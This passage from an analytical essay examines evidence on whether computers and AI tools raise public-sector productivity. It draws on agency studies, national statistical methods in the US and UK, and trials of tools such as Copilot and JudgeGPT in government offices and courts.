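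From the third year, the office is using an asset that took 20 caseworker-years to build. If financing and updating it takes the equivalent of 20 percent of that time each year, the office is in effect using four more caseworkers than its payroll shows. Dividing 850 by 104 gives 8.2, so the true gain is about 2 percent rather than 6. The office also needs more than three years of higher output to make up for the cases it did not close during the redesign.

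An evaluator who stopped after two years would conclude that the technology had failed. But the J-curve can explain disappointing figures only if the office made the investment it depends on, which someone could check. An office that bought software licences and changed nothing else has no hidden asset and no particular reason to expect an upturn.

### Computers in 44 federal agencies

Most early research concerned private firms, but Lehr and Lichtenberg (1998), in *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in US Federal Government Agencies, 1987–92*, asked whether agencies that added computers fastest also raised their output per employee fastest. They took output from a productivity series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics then published, and the value of each agency's computers from a market research firm. They allowed for growth in pay, in other spending per employee and in staff numbers.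 They also interviewed some officials.

They found a strong positive relationship. An earlier version covering 44 agencies, *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in Federal Government Agencies, 1987 to 1992* (1996), estimated the output elasticity of computers at 0.06. An agency with 10 percent more computer capital per employee therefore produced about 0.6 percent more per employee, and one with twice as much produced about 4 percent more.

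The estimate is imprecise. One of the regressions in Lehr and Lichtenberg's *Supplemental Regression Results* (1998) has a standard error of 0.023, so doubling an agency's computers could plausibly go with anything from 1 to 7 percent more output. The relationship also disappeared when they counted machines instead of adding up their value. Lehr and Lichtenberg conclude that total value is the relevant measure, which is reasonable, since one powerful system may do more than many cheap terminals. But the result then depends on one way of measuring computers, in a small sample over five years.

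The computers also weren't assigned at random. By comparing growth rates, the study removes any permanent difference between good and bad agencies, but it can't remove the effect of a new director who buys computers and improves the agency in other ways at the same time.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the claim that bureaucracies block gains. If agencies had routinely concealed everything that computers saved them, those that bought more computers would have reported no more output than the rest. The federal estimate is also at least as large as those for private firms, which one of Brynjolfsson and Hitt's methods put at about 0.01 when measured over one year and 0.04 over seven. The comparison is rough, because an organisation that depends more on computers tends to have a higher elasticity even if it uses them no better, and because the federal estimate is uncertain enough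 to overlap with most of the private range. Agencies may also have hidden part of the gain and reported the rest.

### Two agencies that treated their staff differently

The Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions, and the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, expanded their computing enormously between 1970 and 1990. *Management Strategy, Investment in IT, and Productivity* (Laudon, Marr and Sessions, 1995) compared the results.

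Social Security hired heavily in the 1970s while its computer systems came close to failing. Its leaders then drew up a billion-dollar plan to modernise them. The Reagan White House accepted the plan on condition that the agency shed 25,000 employees. Staffing had peaked at 87,000 in 1979, and the agency eventually cut 23,000 posts. The number of clients per employee fell until the mid-1980s, then rose sharply.

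Presidents and Congress liked the tax service because it brought in money, so nobody demanded cuts from it. It increased its computing power 30-fold and its staff from 61,000 to 121,000, but it processed about as many forms per employee in 1990 as in 1970.

Laudon and colleagues could not attribute the difference to the nature of the work, because they estimated that staff and computers contributed to output in similar ways in the two agencies. Their equation for the tax service implies that the extra computing power alone raised the number of forms processed by about a third, while doubling the staff added only about a fifth. By these estimates, the computers helped, but the agency hired so many people that output per employee did not change.

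The measures are crude. Many tax officials pursue evaders and process no forms, so forms per employee leaves out their work. The number of Social Security clients depends mainly on how many people retire, so cutting staff raises clients per employee even if callers wait longer. Laudon and colleagues had no data on service quality. With only 21 yearly observations for each agency, they also risked mistaking two rising trends for cause and effect.

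Still, neither history looks much like an agency concealing savings. The White House set the cuts at Social Security before it paid for the computers, so they did not depend on the agency reporting a saving. Laudon and colleagues report that the tax service lobbied for more staff and more computers, using misleading figures on tax evasion, and that Congress and the president agreed. It therefore had no need to hide savings. Its behavior resembles Niskanen's first theory, in which a bureau seeks the largest budget it can get, more than the ratchet effect.

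### Computers in police departments

The largest study of computers in public agencies found no gain from computers alone. *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2007) combined surveys of American police departments from 1987 to 2003 with FBI crime records. About 8,600 departments appear in the data at least once. The share of surveyed departments with any computers rose from less than a fifth in 1987 to more than 90 percent by 2003.

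Garicano and Heaton scored each department by how many of nine tasks it did with computers, such as dispatching officers and storing arrest records. They compared each department with itself over time, after removing changes common to all departments in a given year. The table shows the estimated effects of going from doing none of the nine tasks with computers to doing all of them.

| Measure | Average | Estimated change |
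|---|---|---|
| Clearance rate (arrests as a share of reported offences) | 23% | No detectable change |
| Reported offences per 100 residents | 3.4 | Up 0.3 |
| Number of employees | 197 | Up about 9% |
| Share of staff in technical support | 12% | Up 7 points |
| Share of staff in field operations | 61% | No detectable change |
| Training for new officers | 669 hours | Up 201 hours |

The sample is so large that the margin of error for the clearance rate result is only about 1.2 percentage points either way, so Garicano and Heaton can rule out a large improvement. They also tested whether the benefit came later. Computer use in the previous survey, usually three years earlier, made no difference to clearance rates, and going back one more survey gave similar results. These results could still fit a J-curve with a longer dip, but not one that turns up within a few years.

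The federal government paid for some of this technology through a grant programme, promising that it would reduce officers' desk work and give them more time for community policing. Yet the share of staff in field operations did not rise, while departments hired more people to look after the systems. Officers already on patrol may have spent less time on paperwork, which the survey would not have measured. If they did not, the technology seems to have produced either no gain or one that the departments absorbed.

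Keeping records on computers also made police departments look worse, because the number of offences they recorded rose by about 10 percent. Recorded thefts rose, but recorded murders and car thefts did not, as one would expect if officers were recording more of the crimes that used to go unrecorded. Few murders or car thefts would have gone unrecorded before, because people nearly always report a murder and car owners need a police report to claim on their insurance.

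Suppose a police department solves 220 of 1,000 recorded offences, a clearance rate of 22 percent. If it then records 1,100 offences and still solves 220, its rate drops to 20 percent, although its officers are doing the same work and its records are better. In the published version of the study, Garicano and Heaton (2010) call this "the appearance of lower productivity". But they still found no gain after adjusting for the extra reporting, as the estimated effect of computers on crime was close to zero.

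### Compstat

Garicano and Heaton did find better results where computers came with a particular style of management. In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced Compstat, which other cities copied. It combined up-to-date crime maps with early-morning meetings where commanders had to explain how they were responding.

Garicano and Heaton counted a department as using such a system if it combined five things: computers for analysing crime, better-educated or better-trained officers, a problem-solving approach, feedback from the public, and officers assigned by area. About 11 percent of 1,768 departments qualified. Their clearance rates were about 2 percentage points higher than at other departments, a difference of roughly a tenth of the average rate. They also had less reported crime. None of the five practices reliably improved clearance rates by itself.

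This evidence is much weaker than the evidence that computers alone did nothing. The survey covered most of these practices only from 1997, and departments answered inconsistently from year to year, so Garicano and Heaton had to compare departments with one another instead of following each one over time. They call the result "only suggestive". A well-run department might adopt all five practices and also solve more crimes for other reasons. The survey also had no question about the famous meetings. Its questions about feedback were about how departments used surveys of citizens.

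Pressure on commanders could also have distorted the figures, as targets did in English hospitals. A department that solved 220 of 1,000 offences could raise its clearance rate from 22 to 24 percent by not recording about 90 of the unsolved ones, and its recorded crime rate would fall too. Garicano and Heaton do not report that this happened, but their results don't rule it out.

### How both studies can be right

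Much of a federal office's output can be counted, such as processed claims, and a computer does a large part of that processing. A police computer can retrieve a suspect's record in seconds, but the case may still depend on finding a witness. In Wilson's terms, claims processing is production work, where AI gains should be easiest to see, while detective work is closer to craft.

The two studies also measured computers differently. Lehr and Lichtenberg used the value of the equipment, so an agency that replaced weak machines with powerful ones scored higher. The police study counted the tasks that departments used computers for, so an excellent dispatch system scored the same as a poor one. If quality matters more than the number of tasks, the police study would tend to understate the benefit of computers.

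Management could explain the rest. Few police departments combined computers with all five practices that Garicano and Heaton looked for, so the average department might have gained nothing even if those few gained a lot. More of the federal agencies may have reorganised their work, but Lehr and Lichtenberg's figures don't show whether they did.

The federal result may also be partly spurious. In the police data, departments with more computers at first seemed to solve more property crimes. That advantage vanished when Garicano and Heaton compared each department only with itself over time, which suggests that better departments had bought more computers. Lehr and Lichtenberg avoid that particular error by using growth rates, but their data cover only 44 agencies over five years, which leaves little room for further checks.

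Both studies are evidence against a strong version of the claim that agencies hide their productivity gains. Federal agencies reported more output when they had more computers, even though they had no promise that their budgets would be left alone. Police departments showed no gain, but they openly reported more support staff, longer training and more crime, and the best results came from departments that had changed how they worked. If bureaucracies blocked the benefits of computers, they seem to have done so mostly by not changing how they worked.

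## How is the output of government measured?

Lehr and Lichtenberg could look for productivity gains from computers in federal agencies because the Bureau of Labor Statistics then counted what those agencies produced. It has since stopped, and American statisticians now estimate most government output from what it costs. British statisticians count activities where they can. Under either method, an office can save time with AI and report this openly without the gain appearing in the official figures.

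Government output is hard to measure because, as Mises saw, public services have no market price. To measure a bakery's output, a statistician can divide its sales by an index of bread prices. Prices also let her add different products together. If a wedding cake sells for as much as 100 loaves, she counts it as 100 loaves, because that is what customers think it is worth. Nobody buys a benefit decision, so she has no sales figure and no obvious way to decide how many changes of address equal one disability claim. For a service such as national defence, even the unit of output is hard to define.

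### Output as cost

Most countries' statisticians fall back on the cost-based output convention, which values government output at the cost of producing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, adds up three costs in its handbook *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment* (2019). In 2012 these were $1,556bn for staff, $1,005bn for purchased goods and services, and $433bn for wear on buildings and equipment, so output was $2,994bn. A firm's output can be worth more than it cost, but general government's cannot, because the convention defines the two amounts as equal.

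To track output over time, statisticians remove inflation from these costs, which leaves the quantity of inputs. If inputs grow by 2 percent, statisticians record 2 percent more output. Measured productivity cannot change, because it is output divided by inputs and both grow at the same rate. BEA acknowledges that this method assumes no change in productivity and would prefer to measure the services themselves.

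Suppose an agency spends 100, and AI then lets it do the same work for 90, with prices and wages unchanged. The table compares the output statisticians would record if they valued it at cost and if they counted the work done.

| What the agency does | Output at cost | Productivity at cost | Output by count | Productivity by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: spends 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
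| Does the same work for 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| Still spends 100 and serves 11 percent more people | 100 | 100 | 111 | 111 |
| Spends 5 more on software that doesn't help | 105 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

When output is measured by cost, the agency that saves money appears to have produced less, the one that serves more people appears to have produced the same amount as before, and the one that wasted money appears to have produced more. In the second row, GDP also falls by 10 at first, although the public gets the same service. If private firms hire the people the agency no longer needs, GDP recovers, but the gain appears in those firms' industries.

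Measured government output closely follows staffing, as a recent American example shows. In early 2025, roughly 75,000 federal workers accepted an offer to resign later, and most could stop work at once on full pay. BEA estimated that about 15 percent had to keep working, and it lowered its measure of real federal output to account for the others. It would have made the same adjustment if their colleagues had used AI to do all the missing work. According to BEA's *Real Gross Output of General Government*, the real value added by American government grew by 2.3 percent in 2024 and not at all in 2025, but those figures mainly track how much labour and equipment governments used.

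The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) avoids the problem by leaving general government out of its headline productivity figures, because including it would bias the trend towards zero (BLS 2014). *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a BLS methods handbook last updated in September 2025, still excludes it. The business sector, which the figures do cover, made up about 75 percent of GDP in 2012. It includes public bodies that charge for what they do, such as the Postal Service. America's headline labour productivity could therefore rise if AI sped up mail sorting, but not if it sped up benefit claims.

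### The federal count that ended in 1996

The United States once had a better measure. From 1973, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked each federal agency with at least 200 employees to report what it produced and how much labour it used. After budget cuts ended the programme, *The Federal Productivity Measurement Program* (Fisk and Forte, 1997) presented the final results.

The figures run from 1967 to 1994, when they covered 255 organisations in 60 agencies, with 2 million employees, or about 69 percent of the executive branch's civilian staff. Fisk and Forte list some of the more than 2,500 things that agencies counted, including insurance claims processed, trademark applications settled, acres of fine lawn maintained and cattle herds tested for disease. The statisticians weighted each item by the labour it had needed in a base year, so a task that took two hours counted twice as much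 as one that took an hour.

Output per employee grew by 1.1 percent a year, against 1.4 percent in private business outside farming. Growth was fastest in finance and accounting, at 3.8 percent a year over 27 years, while staff there shrank by 1.5 percent a year. Fisk and Forte credit new accounting systems and automation, such as electronic payments. In this routine office work, computers saved labour and agencies cut staff, and both changes showed up in the official figures.

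Agencies took part in the programme voluntarily and supplied most of the data themselves. The programme counted outputs and ignored outcomes, so a job-training scheme got credit for each person it trained, whether or not that person later earned more. The results also depended on which agencies were included. Between 1987 and 1991, most of the period Lehr and Lichtenberg studied, productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year in the full data but fell by 0.4 percent a year once statisticians removed the Defense Department, government enterprises and offices that served other agencies.

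When asked why output per employee had changed, managers most often cited a change in workload, followed by automation and investment. As in the office of 100 caseworkers, staff with time to spare can raise output only when they have more cases to close.

### Counting and weighing in Britain

In 2003 Britain's national statistician asked the economist Tony Atkinson how to measure government output. *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson, 2005) recommended that statisticians count services directly where they can and adjust the count for quality, principles that British statisticians still follow. Patterson, reviewing progress on the recommendations, estimated that better measurement added 5.1 percentage points to the measured growth of government output between 1995 and 2005, or about half a point a year.

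The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) now combines activities into a cost-weighted activity index. Suppose a benefits office processes 500 new claims at £90 each and 1,000 changes of address at £10 each. The next year it processes 550 claims and 900 changes of address. A simple count would fall from 1,500 to 1,450, but at the first year's costs, the value of the work rises from £55,000 to £58,500, so the index rises by 6.4 percent. ONS then divides the output index by an index of all inputs, including purchased software, so an AI tool raises productivity only if it saves more than it costs.

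The weights show what a service costs to provide, which may differ from its value to the public. Atkinson accepted them because nothing better was feasible. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) mostly does the same, but allows other weights where there is strong evidence that they reflect value better.

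Quality adjustment then raises or lowers the output figure according to how good the service was. The table uses ONS figures for 2023, the latest year with full quality data. Two of the unadjusted figures, for courts and prisons and for benefits administration, are calculated from ONS growth rates for output and inputs.

| Service | Productivity growth before quality adjustment | After | What the adjustment draws on |
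|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.0% | 2.8% | Survival after surgery, waiting times, patients' experience |
| Education | 0.5% | 1.9% | Exam attainment, pupils' well-being |
| Courts, prisons, probation and fire services | −1.9% | −9.1% | Court delays, reoffending, prison safety |
| Benefits administration | 10.5% | 10.6% | Fraud and error |
| Tax administration | −2.8% | −2.5% | The gap between tax owed and tax paid |
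| All public services | 1.0% | 1.4% | |

Adjusting for quality made little difference to the total but completely changed the result for courts and prisons, which handled more work while delays, reoffending and violence got worse. An AI tool that helped courts process more cases could therefore appear as a loss in the adjusted figures if backlogs grew at the same time.

### What Britain measures, and what it finds

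ONS measured 61.9 percent of public service output directly in 2023. It still sets output equal to inputs for defence, for immigration and citizenship, and for a large group of "other" services that includes housing, economic affairs and general public services. Together these three make up almost 27 percent of spending. ONS does the same for parts of other services, including the roughly 12 percent of healthcare that private and charitable providers deliver and nearly half of policing. In 2023 it also temporarily returned to this method for adult social care because of data problems.

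The "other" group probably includes much of the policy and administrative work that civil servants use AI assistants for. Even if every official in this group doubled their output, the ONS would record no productivity growth.

Immigration shows how misleading the convention can be. Inputs rose by 20.6 percent in 2023, mainly because more people needed asylum services, including accommodation that often cost much more than usual. Under the convention, recorded output rose by the same percentage. If AI had helped officials decide claims sooner, so that fewer applicants needed housing, recorded output would have been lower. ONS says it will prioritize finding a direct measure.

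In its newest estimates, published in November 2026, ONS put productivity growth across public services at 0.3 percent in the year to June 2026. Growth was 0.7 percent in 2024 and 0.5 percent in 2025, close to the average of 0.7 percent in the decade before the pandemic. Productivity in 2025 was still 2.9 percent below its 2019 level.

These figures show no large gain from AI, but they could easily miss a modest one. Quality data arrive about two years late, so the figures leave out any change in quality after 2023, including any improvement in decisions due to AI. ONS also gives a range of −1.9 to 2.9 percent for growth in 2025, based on how far its early estimates have differed from its later ones. Benefits administration accounts for only 1.5 percent of spending, so if every benefits office achieved the 6 percent gain of the office of 100 caseworkers, total productivity would rise by less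 than a tenth of a percentage point.

The figures for single services are more useful. Productivity in benefits administration was 18.1 percent higher in 2023 than in 2019. In 2023, its inputs fell 7.4 percent, probably because agencies kept fewer temporary staff, while its output grew 2.4 percent. Large gains in administrative work can therefore appear in official statistics when an agency handles more cases with fewer people. The ONS account does not link the productivity gain to AI.

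### Where counting goes wrong

Counting activities can make an improvement look like a fall in productivity. Britain's Universal Credit replaced six benefits with one to remove duplicated work, so a claimant who had several case files now has one. The UK Statistics Authority calculates that a plain count of files could have shown productivity falling by up to 86 percent. ONS dropped the count in 2018 and set output equal to inputs instead. It has since returned to direct measurement, following the review's advice to weight claims by the amount of benefit they deliver. If AI combines several official procedures into one, counting procedures could likewise understate productivity.

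Moving work to a cheaper channel raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an office answers 1,000 enquiries a day, and a phone call costs £10 while a chatbot's answer costs £1. When the chatbot's share rises from 10 to 50 percent, the daily cost falls by 40 percent, from £9,100 to £5,500. If statisticians weight each channel by its own cost, output also falls by 40 percent and productivity does not change. If they give both channels the same weight, output is unchanged and productivity rises by 65 percent. The review recommends equal weights for services of equal value, and ONS already counts a hospital procedure the same whether or not the patient stays overnight. But to apply this rule, someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is as good as a phone call.

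Prevention is harder still. Suppose an AI tool checks 1,000 applications for mistakes at £5 each, and this prevents 50 appeals that would have cost £400 each. A cost-weighted count adds £5,000 for the checks and loses £20,000 for the appeals, so the office seems to have produced £15,000 less. The review proposes to value a preventive service by what it avoids:

value of one check = fall in the chance of an appeal × cost of an appeal = 5% × £400 = £20

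The 1,000 checks are then worth £20,000, which makes up for the missing appeals. Recorded output stays the same while spending falls by £15,000, so productivity rises. The method needs good evidence that the checks caused the fall in appeals, and the review would limit it to a list of services agreed in advance. The review also warns that crediting prevention for one disease and not for others might draw money towards that disease for no good reason.

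Counts can also rise without any improvement. Suppose an office closes 800 cases a day, half of them easy ones that cost £30 each and half hard ones that cost £90 each. If it shifts to 550 easy cases and 350 hard ones, it does the same £48,000 of work, but a count that treats all cases alike rises by 12.5 percent. Weighting easy and hard cases separately would solve this, if the records distinguished them. AI tools may well help most with easy cases, so they could shift the mix in this way. Better record-keeping can distort counts too, as it did for police departments that computerised.

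Quality adjustment corrects some of these errors, but someone has to decide which kinds of quality matter most. If AI makes decisions 10 percent faster and 5 percent less accurate, measured quality rises by 2.5 percent when speed and accuracy have equal weight, but falls by 2 percent when accuracy has four-fifths of the weight. For public order and safety, ONS took its weights from the inspection regime that ministers had set out in Parliament, reasoning that elected ministers came closest to expressing what society wants. The review lists alternatives such as surveys and the value people place on well-being, but people who disagree about the purpose of prisons will still disagree about how productive prisons are.

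### Which AI gains would show

The table assumes that staff and agencies report everything honestly. Its middle column applies to American general government and to the British services whose output the ONS sets equal to inputs.

| What AI changes | Where statisticians value output by inputs | Where British statisticians count activities |
|---|---|---|
| The same cases with fewer staff | Output falls, productivity is unchanged | Productivity rises |
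| More cases with the same staff | No change | Output and productivity rise |
| Sounder decisions | No change | Productivity rises if a quality measure covers them, about two years later |
| Fewer people needing the service | Output falls if spending does | Output falls, unless statisticians credit the prevention |
| Better policy advice | No change | No change, because ONS does not count advice |

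Dkhissi, Sacks Ferrari and Zwijnenburg (2025), in *Comparability of economic growth estimates during COVID-19*, found that differences in how countries measure output affected comparisons of health output during the pandemic, but not comparisons of education output or total growth. A large AI gain confined to public agencies would be more likely to distort comparisons of total growth, because one country could record it as growth while another recorded nothing.

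Researchers can count output at individual agencies even when national statisticians do not. *Productivity and the Enactment of a Macro Culture* (Laudon and Marr, 1994) did this for three American agencies, including the FBI. Without such a count, a flat productivity figure for American government is not evidence that officials are hiding gains from AI or that AI has produced none.

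## What have trials of AI in government found?

Results range from no detectable time saving among American police officers to a 37 percent rise in output among Brazilian court clerks. In most trials, staff estimated how much time they saved. A few trials timed individual tasks, and two trials in courts counted finished work.

### Asking staff how much time they saved

The 26 minutes in the example of the 100 caseworkers comes from the British government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service gave licences to 20,000 officials in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey in which they estimated the time they saved by choosing from bands that ran from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The evaluators took the midpoint of each band, counted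 the top band as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. The evaluation had no comparison group.

Keen users were probably more likely to answer the survey. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used the tool, but usage records suggest that about 20 percent of licence holders had not opened it in the previous month. If those people saved nothing, and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used it, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to about 21. A larger survey would not show whether people estimate their own savings accurately. The government told MPs that the trial had used a robust methodology (UK Parliament, 2025), but the evaluators were more cautious and advised readers to consult other research on how reported savings translate into real impact.

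The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 3,549 head-office staff who had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, but to no front-line staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 of these users with 2,535 non-users from similar grades and business areas. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and summarising documents. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the department estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day.

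That estimate depends heavily on an adjustment for interest in AI. Without it, the analysts found a saving of only 10 to 12 minutes. They argue that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would make an unadjusted comparison understate the benefit. This is plausible, but the department asked users how interested they had been only after they had worked with Copilot for some time, which may have affected how they remembered it. Nobody recorded how long either group took before the trial, and the department did not hand out licences at random, so we can't tell from the data which figure is closer to the truth.

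It is also unclear what the 19 minutes covers. It matches the average of the department's estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Someone who saved the estimated time on all eight tasks would save 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30 percent of users said they saved more than an hour. The 19 minutes is therefore not a corrected version of the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, although both are in minutes per day.

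### What one department deducted

The Department for Business and Trade examined its time savings more closely. It had 1,000 Copilot licences for the last three months of 2024, and gave about 70 percent to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) uses 300 of these diaries, a response rate of 32 percent. The randomly chosen staff held about 30 percent of the licences but supplied only 18 percent of the diaries.

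The department then made two deductions. Suppose an official makes a chart with Copilot in half an hour and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand, an apparent saving of an hour and a half. If she never uses the chart, or made it only because she had Copilot, the department instead counts the half-hour as a loss.

| Task | Mean hours saved, as reported | After deducting unused output | After also deducting new tasks |
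|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Making images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Meeting notes and summaries | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

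The apparent saving on data analysis shrinks by more than two-thirds, mostly because staff ran analyses they would not otherwise have attempted. The saving on drafting hardly changes, presumably because staff had to write most of the documents anyway.

Multiplying each average by the number of times staff recorded the task gives a rough total for the week. Across the 15 kinds of task for which the department published all three figures, the saving falls from about 1,390 hours to about 600. That is a drop from about 56 minutes to about 24 minutes per working day for each person who kept a diary. The average saving across all licence holders was probably smaller, since a third of them did not use Copilot that week.

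The second deduction is harsh because it treats every new task as worthless. The final column is therefore a better measure of how much Copilot reduced existing work than of its overall benefit.

The department also watched 11 people do the same made-up tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
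|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in less than a third of the time. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, even though the diaries showed a time saving on that task after both deductions. They finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner, which a manager who counted only finished slides would have recorded as a productivity gain, but the slides were much worse.

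Each group had only two or three people, so one unusually skilled person could account for any of these differences, and the department says to treat the results with caution. But the conflicting results on data analysis are a reason to doubt the diaries, since people may not know how long a task would have taken them without AI.

Some staff told interviewers that they put the time they saved into policy work and strategy. Others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. The department found no "robust evidence to suggest that time savings are leading to improved productivity", but added that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. Six colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement either, but that is a very small sample of a department. The department did not measure output, so its finding is only weak evidence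 that Copilot had no effect on productivity.

### Timing real work

The work of asylum caseworkers is much more like that of the office of 100 caseworkers. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested one tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and another that searches guidance on the countries people have fled. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not, using the times caseworkers logged for each case.

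Summaries cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32 percent. The search tool saved them 37 minutes a case. Reviewers spot-checked decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools.

The caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices because they were available, not because they were typical. Specialists also checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute figure does not account for the time they spent checking. The evaluation reports the minutes saved on each case but not whether anyone decided more cases in a week. The Home Office did not assess value for money, which it said would require a larger sample, the costs of full deployment and an understanding of how the wider system would have to change.

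All asylum decision-makers had the search tool by November 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025), and the Home Office planned to roll out the summary tool in the new year. Any large gain could now appear in the number of decisions per caseworker. But outsiders may have trouble learning more about the original pilots, because Britain's information regulator ruled in June 2026 that the department could withhold information about their evaluation, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). The ruling was based on policy-making and confidentiality, so the refusal is not evidence that the Home Office is concealing a gain.

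In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 of 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports with Draft One, a tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio. The other 43 worked as usual. The trial used the department's computer records of when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports, rather than officers' own estimates.

The tool made no significant difference to how long a report took. Its maker, Axon, had publicised an officer's statement that colleagues spent 82 percent less time on reports. The trial rules out a gain that large, but not a modest one. In the version of the analysis that best limits the influence of a few very long reports, the tool could plausibly have made report writing anywhere from 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower. The trial would probably have missed a gain of 6 percent, which is what the 26 minutes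 equals in the caseworker office.

Adams and colleagues suggest that Draft One may not have helped because officers spend much of their time on a report entering details of people and property, which the tool does not do for them. Many officers also already use templates for common incidents, and they have to check and correct whatever the tool writes.

Even when a computer records how long a report takes, an officer who finishes early can hide it by waiting to submit the report. Nothing suggests that the officers in Manchester did this, but the trial had no way to detect it.

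### Counting what courts produce

Courts record how many cases they finish, so researchers can measure more than the minutes saved. In Fortaleza, Brazil, court clerks prepare the paperwork that follows each judge's ruling, such as a letter summoning a defendant. A tool called MIDAS groups similar rulings so that a clerk can prepare their documents in a batch. It uses an older kind of AI that compares texts but does not generate them.

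*AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) followed 62 clerks for about six weeks in 2025. The 37 clerks with MIDAS, an AI tool, each completed about 10 more documents a day than the 25 without it, or 37 percent more. The time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12.

The researchers randomly divided the rulings between the two groups, so neither got easier work. But they did not randomly divide the clerks, and the faster ones may have ended up with the tool. Managers gave each clerk a daily list of rulings and logged what the clerks completed. This may help explain why so much of the gain appeared as output, since a clerk who finished a batch early could go on to the next ruling on the list. Pierri and colleagues note, however, that the extra documents may only move the bottleneck to another stage. A defendant who gets a summons sooner does not benefit much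 if the judge can't hear the case for another year.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

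Judges who received additional training used the AI tool about four times as much as those who took only the general course. Court districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved about 1,850 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges did not report heavier workloads.

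The experiment assigned the tool to individual judges, but the case counts in the court records were by district. The estimate therefore comes from comparing districts where different numbers of judges had the tool, which is less direct than comparing individual judges. Mehmood and colleagues ran several checks on this, and their main result held.

They also estimate that JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38 for every dollar spent, valuing the extra cases at the salaries of the additional judges the courts would otherwise have needed. The public got more for its money, but a finance ministry looking only at the judicial budget would not have seen a saving.

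Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases and the Brazilian state's had more than a million, so anyone who worked faster had more cases to move on to. The tools also sped up work that the courts already counted. An official who writes emails faster has no similar backlog to work through, and the time saved doesn't increase anything the office counts.

### Where the gains went

In the Copilot trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, 89 percent of staff who reported saving time said they used it for other work, and about 60 percent also used it to improve their work or to plan. Some of that other work may have been valuable, such as projects that had been waiting for attention, and some may not. Nobody measured what it produced, so the saved time may or may not have increased the department's output.

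Staff at the Department for Business and Trade told their own department how many hours they had saved, in diaries that identified them by work email address. This counts against the idea that staff are hiding their gains. But about two-thirds of licence holders did not return the diary, and anyone who wanted to hide a saving could have been among them.

People in these trials may also have had a reason to exaggerate how much time they saved. Among Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions, 77 percent were extremely interested in keeping their licences, and the evaluators warn that this may have biased their answers. Workers who feared a higher caseload would have had a reason to understate their savings, but in a short trial with limited licences, the fear of losing a useful tool is probably stronger.

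*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public workers in ten countries, conducted in March 2025. Among those who used generative AI, 79 percent said it had made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had raised their employers' expectations of them, which is the penalty that the ratchet theory requires. The researchers recruited people through an online panel, so the figures may not hold for public workers in general.

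The 29 percent could mean that most managers don't raise their demands when staff become more productive, in which case staff have little to fear. It could also mean that most managers don't know about the gains because staff are hiding them. To tell which, researchers would need to find out whether the managers knew.

AI seems to bring no gain on some tasks. The police trial found no overall gain, and the business department's evaluation found that staff spent more time on scheduling and images when they used Copilot. These tools date from 2024, and their models have since improved a great deal.

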